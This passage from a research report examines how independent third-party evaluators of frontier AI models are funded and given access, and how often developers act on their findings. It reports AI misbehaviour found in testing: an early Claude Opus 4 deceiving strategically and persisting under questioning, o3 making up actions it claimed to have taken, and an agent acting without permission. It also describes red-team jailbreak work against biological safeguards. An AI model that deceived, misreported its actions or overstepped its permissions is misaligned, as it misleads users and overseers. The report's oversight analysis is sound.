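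Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its own inquiry. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. In a letter of 8 October they denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR. They also denied telling *The Information*, a technology news site, about concerns over OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They wrote that abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up. They also feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access.

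Accounts of the reasons for the dismissals differ. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it but they had not.

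OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the company defended the dismissals again after the letter appeared, citing a "thorough investigation". The public evidence doesn't show whether the three broke a reasonable rule, or whether OpenAI punished them for being open with an evaluator.

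OpenAI kept working with METR and named it as one of its embedded assessors less than six weeks after the letter. It is harder to tell whether employees now speak less freely to outsiders. Employees at least know from the approved list for Apollo's pilot who may talk to Apollo's team, but the list also makes it hard for anyone not on it to raise a concern privately.

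## How do payment and dependence on access affect what evaluators test and report?

An evaluator whose contract lets it publish a damaging finding may still hesitate, because it will want access to the company's next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes today's outside evaluators as dependent on companies' goodwill. It aims for a system in which evaluators keep their access and income whatever they find.

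### What each side wants

Evaluators need access most of all, and at first they had no guarantee of it. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reproduces a statement in which METR described its early pre-release tests with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and wrote that it did not yet have formal commitments on access.

Evaluators also need money and attention, and a striking finding can bring in both. Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and found that the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. In an appeal for donations, *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, Transluce mentions that its report got more views on social media than OpenAI's own release of o3. Transluce was trying to raise $11 million that year.

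Individual evaluators also have career and financial interests. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR founder Beth Barnes explains that METR hires people who might otherwise work at AI companies and has to compete with those companies on pay. A METR researcher could therefore later work for a company that METR evaluates. Some evaluators used to work for developers and may still own shares in them. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity to reduce real or apparent conflicts with METR's work.

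Developers want to release models quickly, but they also want customers and governments to believe their safety claims, and they want to learn of serious flaws before the public does. OpenAI writes that outside assessments help validate its safety claims and protect it against blind spots. These two aims can conflict, because a developer that mainly wants credibility may prefer a reputable evaluator with modest demands, even though its harshest critic would be the better choice for early warning.

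### Less time to test

Release schedules have cut into testing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Testers of GPT-4 had had about six months, and one of them told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. The newspaper's anonymous sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient, which may explain part of the change, but automation doesn't help much when an evaluator needs to design a new test. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 were also short.

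A launch date can affect what evaluators test as well as how well they test it. An evaluator that expects five days for testing will probably reuse an old test, which the developer may already have seen. It also has a reason not to ask for more time, because a developer in a hurry can invite another evaluator.

### A small calculation

Suppose an evaluator has found a problem and is deciding whether to publish it. In the simplest version, it publishes if

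*R > p × V,*

where *R* is what it gains in reputation, *p* is the chance that publishing will cost it its access to the developer's models, and *V* is what that access is worth. All the numbers that follow are invented.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator would gain $300,000 in new donations by publishing a serious problem, but it thinks publishing would carry a 20% chance of losing access. It values that access at $2 million, made up of $1.2 million in fees from the developer and $800,000 in value to its research. The expected cost of publishing is 0.2 × $2 million, or $400,000, which is more than the donations, so the evaluator keeps quiet.

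Pooled funding would change the answer. If developers paid into a common fund that paid the evaluator whether or not this developer invited it back, the evaluator would risk only the $800,000. A rule entitling the evaluator to test the next model might reduce the chance of losing access to 2%, since the developer could still find ways to be unhelpful. A third option is a back-check, in which someone else repeats a random sample of the evaluator's tests. If this created a 10% chance of exposing the omission, and exposure cost the evaluator $1.5 million in lost trust, silence would have an expected cost of $150,000.

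| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Net expected cost of publishing | Serious problem, worth $300,000 to publish | Minor problem, worth $100,000 to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pays and can end access | $400,000 | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet |
| Pooled funding | 0.2 × $800,000 = $160,000 | Publishes | Keeps quiet |
| Guaranteed access | 0.02 × $2 million = $40,000 | Publishes | Publishes |
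| Back-checks | $400,000 − $150,000 = $250,000 | Publishes | Keeps quiet |

The effect of pooled funding also depends on what the evaluator gets from the developer. If the evaluator takes no fees and values the access at $2 million for its research alone, pooled funding makes no difference and the expected cost stays at $400,000. Refusing the developer's money removes the financial pressure, but the evaluator still needs access to the developer's models.

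The calculation covers only publication. Reporting problems to the developer privately carries little risk and may even earn the evaluator another invitation, so an evaluator under this pressure would tend to be franker with the developer than with the public. The calculation also leaves out the evaluator's conscience and the damage to the developer's reputation if it dropped a well-known evaluator after a bad report. A prominent evaluator may run only a small risk, since METR exposed flaws in OpenAI's monitors and still became one of the company's embedded assessors. A new or obscure evaluator may face worse odds, because few people would notice if the invitations stopped.

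### Who funds the evaluators

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside organisations, or just over two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate.

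The researchers also found that the outside evaluators' money came largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The funding was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. Shared funders are hardly surprising in a young field with so few of them, and the finding doesn't show that any funder changed a result. The researchers could count only the ties that evaluators and funders disclosed, so they may have missed some. A simple count also gives a short benchmark the same weight as a month of expert testing.

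Evaluators can depend heavily on one foundation. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models and tracks the industry, received $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*. The same foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, provided Apollo Research's initial funding and had also given money to OpenAI, according to *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI. A foundation doesn't sell models, so it has no commercial reason to want a reassuring result. But if it changed its priorities, several evaluators could lose money at once, and the risks that interest it least may go untested.

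### Four payment policies

OpenAI and three of the evaluators in its embedded programme have different policies on payment.

| Organisation | Payment for evaluations | Other support | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline | May cover the cost of using its models, for example through credits | Payment never depends on the result |
| METR | Has accepted no funding from AI companies | Uses "significant free tokens" from developers; lives mainly on donations | Cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies |
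| Apollo Research | Generally asks for fair market value | None from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate | No payment that depends on the result; staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of its evaluation |
| Transluce | Takes none for its OpenAI pilot | OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and a workplace; donations provide most of its income | Uses donations to put the public interest first when commercial incentives differ |

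Apollo explains in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it charges because it wants evaluation to resemble established industries, in which the people who do the work get paid for it. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it asks for-profit developers for market rates where practical so that its donors don't subsidise them. It caps income from these developers at 10% of its revenue and has turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish.

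METR argues that independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. Its rule on donations has become stricter since Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

None of these policies removes all the pressure. An evaluator that gets the same fee whatever it finds may still want the next contract, although a cap like FAR.AI's limits how much it could lose. METR takes no fees, but the computing power it gets free would be expensive to buy, as the cost of the Hugging Face investigation suggests. When Transluce wrote its appeal, it earned about 20% of its funding and hoped to grow that income into a sustainable business. It lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind as users of Docent, its tool for analysing what AI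 agents do, but does not say whether they pay for it.

### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce set up the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators and researchers, to agree on common rules. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum levels of access, transparency and independence for outside evaluations. METR helped write it, according to METR's *Careers* page.

According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the standard's conditions include rules on contingent compensation and recusal. Contingent compensation is payment that depends on the result, such as a bonus if the model passes. Recusal means that a person with a stake in the result, such as an employee who owns shares in the developer, takes no part in the evaluation. Apollo's own policy has rules on both.

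These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts. But the evaluator in the invented example kept quiet even though its fee did not depend on the result and nobody owned shares. The standard's conditions on access can improve the current evaluation, but a developer that takes part voluntarily can decline the next one. For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues also discuss disclosing conflicts of interest and rotating evaluators so they have less time to grow attached to one company.

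### FrontierMath

Rules on conflicts of interest also do little if readers don't know that a company was involved. In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The first version of its paper did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. In December OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support only around then.

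Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI can see the problems and solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch withholds so that it can test models independently. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3's score, and had agreed orally not to train its models on them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the group should have pushed harder for permission to disclose the partnership from the start, particularly to the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

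Nothing public shows that OpenAI broke its promise. But a company can benefit from seeing a test even if it never trains on it, for example by trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. Readers who thought FrontierMath was an independent test could not allow for that possibility, and some of the mathematicians had no chance to decide whether they wanted to work on a project for OpenAI. The held-back problems protect the test better than an oral promise does.

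FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safety, so the episode had no direct bearing on whether o3 was safe to release. But the same thing could happen with a safety test, and a ban on contingent payment would not prevent it. Readers need to know who paid for a test, who owns it and who has seen the answers.

### The Gujarat experiment

Much stronger evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution and reports the results to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested whether changing this arrangement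 would make the reports more honest.

The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the 233 plants in the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then remeasured pollution at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports. The researchers took their own measurements at control plants too, so they could check the accuracy of auditors' reports in both groups.

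Auditors in the control group systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They put only 7% of plants over the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. (Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary for managers, puts it the other way round and calls falsely rosy reports 80% more likely when the factory chose and paid the auditor. That understates the effect, since an 80% reduction means that such reports were about five times as common under the old system.)

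Plants in the treatment group also reduced their pollution modestly, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts made by the worst polluters.

This is good evidence that changing how auditors are assigned work, paid and supervised makes them report more honestly. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the treatment group got all of them together. A pooled fund for AI evaluations without back-checks might therefore achieve much less than the reform Duflo and colleagues tested.

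AI evaluation also differs from factory auditing, which makes the size of the effect hard to predict. Two technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, whereas a model's risk rating depends heavily on judgement. Random assignment requires auditors who can do one another's jobs, and it could send a biosecurity group to test for deception, because *Frontier AI Auditing* reports only a small number of specialised private evaluators, often focused on particular risks. Most of the evaluators also rely on donations, not fees from the companies they examine, so they probably feel less pressure than Gujarat's auditors did. Plants in Gujarat had a reason to pollute less once the reports became accurate, because a regulator could punish them.

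The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to AI evaluations. An evaluator that a developer chooses, pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient, a concern also common in research on industry sponsorship in medicine. Back-checks may be the easiest part of the experiment to copy. A second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tasks on the same checkpoint and read the transcripts, if the developer kept the checkpoint available.

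### Pooled money and guaranteed access in practice

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. It cites the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning about auditors who depend financially on the companies they examine, and argues that donations are too unpredictable and too small to support enough evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting a fund's money, dividing it up and selecting qualified evaluators as separate problems. Selection may be the hardest, because if the companies controlled the fund together, an evaluator that offended one of them might lose its income from all of them.

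Europe's code of practice expects developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). This goes some way towards guaranteeing access for evaluators as a group, but an evaluator who criticizes a developer benefits only if the developer can't choose others instead.

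Charnock and colleagues quote an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance independently. This leaves the hiring to the developer, and if it can choose the auditor and pay it directly, the arrangement will resemble the one in Gujarat's control group.

### Do evaluators benefit from alarm?

Evaluators may also have reasons to make models look more dangerous. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations, so these groups are in effect campaigning for their sister organisations' income. Leicht also notes that Dan Hendrycks, a leader in AI safety, helped draft SB 1047, a Californian AI bill, while he was involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict of interest,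 but Leicht thinks the bill lost political support because of it.

Leicht also argues that the press rewards frightening results, and that developers can benefit from them too, because a model that can hack or scheme sounds powerful. This may lead evaluators to focus on what a model can do and neglect how often it does it, because a model that misbehaves 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves half the time.

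He would like evaluators to become ordinary businesses with no policy mission, working for governments or civil society groups that have no stake in the industry. That would separate the people who run the tests from those who argue for making them compulsory. But a business also profits from selling more evaluations, so the plan depends on who hires it. A shared funder doesn't make a result wrong, and other researchers can repeat a test if the evaluator publishes enough detail. Repeating a test is easier with a released model than with a confidential checkpoint.

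### Who has to prove what

The ControlAI adviser's essay objects more fundamentally that developers should have to prove their work is safe before they continue, because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction. The adviser argues that evaluators instead let companies proceed until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous, and notes that even the UK AI Security Institute does not aim to call any system "safe". The adviser also reports that insiders said they could not criticise AI companies publicly without losing access to their models. This is the pressure in the invented calculation, but the insiders are anonymous and the essay gives no example of an evaluator that lost access this way.

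Readers of the essay disagreed with much of it. One replied that any law restricting AI companies will need people who can check compliance, so lawmakers can act more easily if evaluators already exist. Another objected that the public already has the burden of proof in common-law countries, where a product is generally unregulated until someone persuades lawmakers to regulate it. American drug companies, for example, did not have to prove that their products were both safe and effective until 1962, when Congress strengthened the law after a disaster and decades of weaker rules. The same reader defended evaluators for hiring from AI companies, saying that expertise is scarce and that financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason.

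When a developer makes a safety case, an argument that its model is safe, the burden of proof stays with the developer. An evaluator can challenge the argument without having to prove that the model is dangerous. The objection that evaluations shift the burden away from the developer is much stronger when an evaluator gets a few days with a model, finds nothing, and the developer cites the result as evidence of safety.

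## How often do companies publicly act on outside findings?

Outside evaluators can publish a damaging finding, but they can't make the company act on it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, Harvard Kennedy School, 18 November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues counted 179 findings that met their criteria for a significant risk. Only 25 of these, or 14%, had led to a specific and proportionate change that a company publicly credited to the finding.

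### From 1,120 findings to 25 responses

The researchers gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in these reports, then narrowed them down.

| Step | Findings | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | |
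| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible hazard | 211 | 19% |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 85% |
| Significant findings with a documented response | 25 | 14% |

The other 154 significant findings, or 86.0%, had no such response. This percentage covers only significant findings, so it doesn't mean companies ignored 86% of what evaluators told them. The researchers set aside 909 of the original 1,120 findings at the first step. Many evaluations produce results that need no repair, such as a model failing every task in a hacking test, and some outside assessments exist mainly to check a developer's own claims, a purpose the Frontier Model Forum lists first in its description of them. The 154 findings without a response make up about 14% of the original 1,120, which happens to match the share of significant findings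 that got one.

Casper and his colleagues fixed their criteria for significant risk in advance, so they could not adjust the criteria to produce a more striking result. They also identified policy responses to 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%). Only one involved binding action. They conclude that formal rules on access, response and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs and transport, could make companies respond more consistently.

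The headline figures combine all evaluators, developers and levels of access, so readers can't tell from them whether companies respond more often to a government institute than to a university, or to findings that arrive before release than to those that arrive after.

### Which findings count as hazards

The researchers used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counts as a hazard. This makes it harder for companies to object that outsiders invented the standard, but the frameworks are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave them overall scores of 8% to about 35%. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, found that the frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds. Careful readers could therefore disagree about whether a finding belongs among the 211.

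Disagreements of this kind probably don't change the result much. If 40 of the unanswered findings were excluded because they were too minor or left the company little time to respond, the response rate would rise from 14% to 18% (25 of 139).

The choice of standard has a larger effect on which dangers the study covers. The frameworks focus on catastrophes such as biological attacks, so a finding that a chatbot encourages self-harm might not count as a hazard, however serious it was. One of the index's reviewers called the companies' definition of dangerous capabilities "overly narrow". Four of the nine companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) had no published framework, so anyone judging their models by this standard has to use another company's.

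### What counts as a response

When a company publicly credits a specific change, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, to an outside finding, the change counts as acting on that finding only if it is proportionate to the risk. Deciding whether it is proportionate is partly a matter of judgement.

Suppose a university lab reports that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent when asked in Zulu. The table applies the study's definition to seven things the company might do in response.

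| What the company does | Is it a documented response? | Is the flaw fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a filter for such requests and publicly credits the laboratory | Yes | Probably |
| Adds the same filter and tells nobody | No | Probably |
| Adds the filter and mentions "feedback from external testers" in a system card | Probably not, because the credit is too vague | Probably |
| Adds the filter and tells only the laboratory, which publishes the news | No, because the company has not documented it | Probably |
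| Credits the laboratory but blocks only the exact wording it used | Doubtful, because the change is hardly proportionate | Barely |
| Publishes detailed reasons for thinking the laboratory is wrong | No | No, though there may be nothing to fix |
| Thanks the laboratory and promises to investigate | No | No |

In three of these cases, the company fixes the flaw, but the fix probably isn't counted. The vague mention in a system card is a realistic example, since *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that system cards often refer to outside evaluators only in general terms. A company that always wrote this way could act on every finding and have none of its fixes counted.

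A reasoned refusal also counts the same as silence, although it is much more useful to readers. For instance, OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations on its gpt-oss tests, so outsiders could judge those reasons. (The recommendations concerned the testing method, so they would probably not have counted as adverse findings anyway.) In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking companies to let evaluators share where their conclusions differ from those of company employees. If companies agreed, researchers could more easily tell whether a company had disagreed with a finding or ignored it.

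There is still a good case for the strict definition. Outsiders can't verify a fix that nobody has described, and a company that has fixed a flaw can credit the evaluator in a sentence. But AI companies have no settled way of doing this. In ordinary software, a security flaw often gets a public identification number, which the vendor can cite when it releases the fix. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) describes the infrastructure for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI as seriously underdeveloped by comparison.

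### How much silent fixes could matter

The study measures documented responses, and the true number of fixes could be much higher. If companies silently fixed a share *s* of the 154 unanswered findings, then

*true response rate = (25 + 154 × s) / 179.*

If they fixed half of them, the true rate would be 102 out of 179, or 57%, instead of 14%.

| Silent fixes among the 154 | True response rate | Share of all fixes that companies credited |
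|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 100% |
| 25 | 28% | 50% |
| 77 | 57% | 25% |
| 154 | 100% | 14% |

The last column may be the easiest to judge. If companies fix most significant findings, they must publicly credit fewer than about 28% of their fixes.

Nobody has measured the percentage of outside findings that companies publicly act on, but it could well be low. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind disclosed that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, and that the model card (its equivalent of a system card) didn't mention them. Nothing connects these changes to an outside finding, but they show that a developer can alter a model between testing and release without recording it in the main public document. Companies may also keep quiet about a fix to avoid helping attackers or people who are suing them.

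However, companies invite evaluators partly to make their safety claims more credible, so they have a reason to publicize fixes. A company that spent months repairing a serious flaw would probably mention it. The true rate is probably above 14%, but the 57% figure is only an example, and there is no evidence that the true rate is close to it.

The rate could also be too high, because a company might credit an evaluator with a change it had already planned or announce a fix that doesn't work. These errors matter less, since excluding all 25 documented responses would lower the rate by only 14 percentage points, whereas silent fixes could raise it by as much as 86.

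Researchers could narrow the range by picking 30 of the 154 unanswered findings at random and retesting them on each company's current models. If half of those 30 flaws had disappeared, the share of all 179 findings that companies had dealt with would probably lie between 43% and 71%, assuming that the 25 documented fixes worked. This wouldn't show that the evaluators had caused the fixes, since a newer model may resist an old attack just because its general training was better.

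Public test results are of little help here because readers can rarely compare a company's account of its model with someone else's. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) compiled 101,955 published results, covering 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations, and both a developer and an outsider had reported results for just 180, or 0.4%.

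Evaluators could avoid much of this uncertainty by checking fixes themselves. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators recommend a period for repairs and later assess whether the developer has dealt with the problem adequately. If the evaluators published these assessments, a future study could count verified fixes, including those the company never announced.

### Findings that never became public

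Casper and his colleagues could count only what outsiders had published. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some findings "remain internal" because some evaluators prefer not to share their full results publicly, including the British and American government institutes for some of their tests. Google DeepMind said that for Gemini 3.1 Pro it published its own high-level summaries of what outside testers found and had the final say over the text. The study would probably have missed any finding that appeared only in such a summary, because no evaluator had published it.

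Other findings reach the public late or with details missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discusses some results of its work at Anthropic for the first time. Charnock and colleagues add that METR left some supporting context out of the report without marking each omission. Without that context, readers may find it harder to tell how serious a weakness was, and so whether the company's response was proportionate.

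Counting unpublished findings could raise or lower the response rate. A company can act on a private warning before launch without embarrassment, but it can also ignore one more easily than a public warning.

### Can the study compare joint and independent work?

The sample probably includes both kinds of work and much in between. METR calls most of its model evaluations partnerships, but that doesn't show who designed the tests, and many evaluators disclose even less. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that 3 of 20 evaluation reports described matters such as how the auditor was selected, its conflicts of interest or the terms of its contract.

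Joint work affects which findings become public, so even perfect labels would not solve the problem. In each invented case below, evaluators find 20 serious flaws, and the company announces any fix it makes to a flaw they publish.

| Invented case | Fixed, never published | Unfixed, never published | Published | Published and publicly fixed | Measured rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
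| Joint work, and the company fixes most flaws before release | 16 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 85% |
| Joint work, and the company hides most flaws | 0 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 5% |
| Independent work, and the evaluators publish everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 25% | 25% |

A study of published findings would score all three arrangements the same. If joint design works as its supporters hope, engineers will fix many flaws before anyone reports them, and those successes will never appear in the data. The data would look the same if companies used joint work to conceal flaws. The 14% figure is therefore not evidence for or against jointly designed evaluations.

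The study also contains little information about embedded assessments. METR's first visit to Anthropic took place before the August 2026 cut-off, but OpenAI announced its four pilots only two days before the study came out.

### Other counts of what companies do

No developer appears to have replied publicly to the study in the two and a half weeks since its publication. Other systematic reviews of company behaviour offer only a rough comparison because they measure different things. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, for example, counts the evaluations that companies cite in their system cards but does not record what the companies did about the results.

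According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. Like the Belfer Center's count, this one can't distinguish models that were tested privately from models that were never tested.

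The Future of Life Institute comes closer to judging how companies respond to outside findings. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded the nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got the highest overall score, 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Three indicators cover outside scrutiny: independent review of a company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. A company can score well on these by inviting scrutiny, even if it doesn't act on the results.

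The index also has a new indicator for how companies respond to serious safety incidents. Reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with having "properly addressed" a case in which an AI agent acted without permission. But incidents differ from evaluation findings, and a company may respond more readily once something has gone wrong in public. The reviewers also combined this indicator with benchmark scores, privacy and military use in a broader grade for current harms, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give it. A company's grade therefore can't be converted into a response rate. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor safety practice because companies control what they disclose.

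## Have jointly designed evaluations changed releases more than independent ones?

Nobody appears to have published a study that directly compares jointly designed and independent evaluations, and the Belfer Center's count doesn't separate them. The best substitute is cases where the developer or the evaluator has described both the finding and what the developer did next.

Of the eight cases below, a joint effort by the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI has the best-documented effect before a release. It changed the safeguards but not the decision to release. Independent testers also got flaws fixed, but only after the product was public. There is no public evidence that an outside finding stopped or delayed a launch in any of the eight cases.

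The cases are unusually well documented, so they are not a fair sample, and a simple count would mean little. Two began with OpenAI's own tests and serve as a comparison. Another comes from the security company Aurascape (2025), which announced in August 2025 that its researchers had found a weakness in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's tool for carrying out tasks on a user's behalf.

| Case | Who designed the test | When the result came | What the testers found | What the developer did | Outcome |
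|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | The UK institute, with OpenAI's engineers | Before and between the two launches | More than a dozen weaknesses | Repaired filters, settings and enforcement | Changed safeguards before release |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Apollo Research, under contract to Anthropic | Before release, on an early version | Frequent deception; Apollo advised against deployment | Released a later version without results from Apollo's tests | Cited the result |
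| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | On the final checkpoint | No reliable measurement, but no sign of a "Critical" ability to improve AI | Nothing visible | At most, cited the result |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | METR | Before release | Nothing that contradicted Anthropic's own assessment | Released the model | Cited the result |
| Security of ChatGPT Agent (2025) | CAISI, with early access | After release | Two weaknesses that an attacker could combine | Fixed them within one business day | Changed safeguards after release |
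| ChatGPT Agent's workspace (2025) | Aurascape | After release | A way to misuse the workspace | Fixed it, according to Aurascape | Changed safeguards after release |
| GPT-4o update (2025) | OpenAI | Before release | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off | Released the update, then withdrew it within days | No change before release; changed availability afterwards |
| GPT-6 Astra's cyber rating (2026) | OpenAI, then the UK institute | OpenAI's before release, the institute's in December | OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" ability; the institute's result supported that rating | Raised the rating and strengthened safeguards after its own tests | Changed the rating and safeguards, but not because of the institute's result |

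### Three months of attack and repair

In May 2025 the UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse for universal jailbreaks, single attacks that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which the institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. The institute chose the attacks, but OpenAI defined misuse and built new test set-ups in response to the results, so this counts as joint design.

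OpenAI gave the testers a helpful-only model, let them read the reasoning of the models that watch for misuse, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A real attacker would not have these advantages. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by further training its classifiers, the models that flag dangerous text, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or correcting faulty product settings.

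OpenAI reports that the institute believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, the team could still find universal attacks, but developing one triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

OpenAI doesn't date the individual repairs, so some may have come after ChatGPT Agent's launch in July but before GPT-5's in August. Other outsiders did prompt fixes before the July launch. VentureBeat reported that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 110 attempts to attack ChatGPT Agent, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds.

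This is good evidence that close collaboration can improve a safeguard before a product's release. It is weaker evidence for joint design in particular, because the institute might have found the same flaws with the same access and its own test plan. The gpt-oss review, another close collaboration, changed a test before release but had no visible effect on the release itself.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

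Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo largely used methods from its own earlier research, so the design was independent, though Anthropic paid for the evaluation and chose which version to supply.

Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. When the model schemed, it was more proactive than earlier models, and it sometimes kept up a deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. But it deceived so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

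Anthropic published this advice in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and called the increase over its previous model highly concerning. It had already noticed that the early version followed harmful standing instructions too readily, and it attributed most of the problem to this fault. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary instruction to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Anthropic also said that artificial details, such as a company called SocialMedia Co., made the real level of risk hard to judge.

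Anthropic reduced the fault in later versions and released the model without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It relied on similar scenarios in its own tests and concluded that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use.

Apollo's advice concerned a version that Anthropic never released to the public, so Anthropic didn't exactly overrule it. But a developer that receives such a warning can show that it has dealt with the problem by asking the same evaluator to test again. Without a second test, outsiders have to trust Anthropic's judgement on the issue Apollo raised. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risk.

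Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen, so it might have improved the final model in the same way without Apollo. The only publicly documented effect of Apollo's findings is the citation.

### Flaws found after launch

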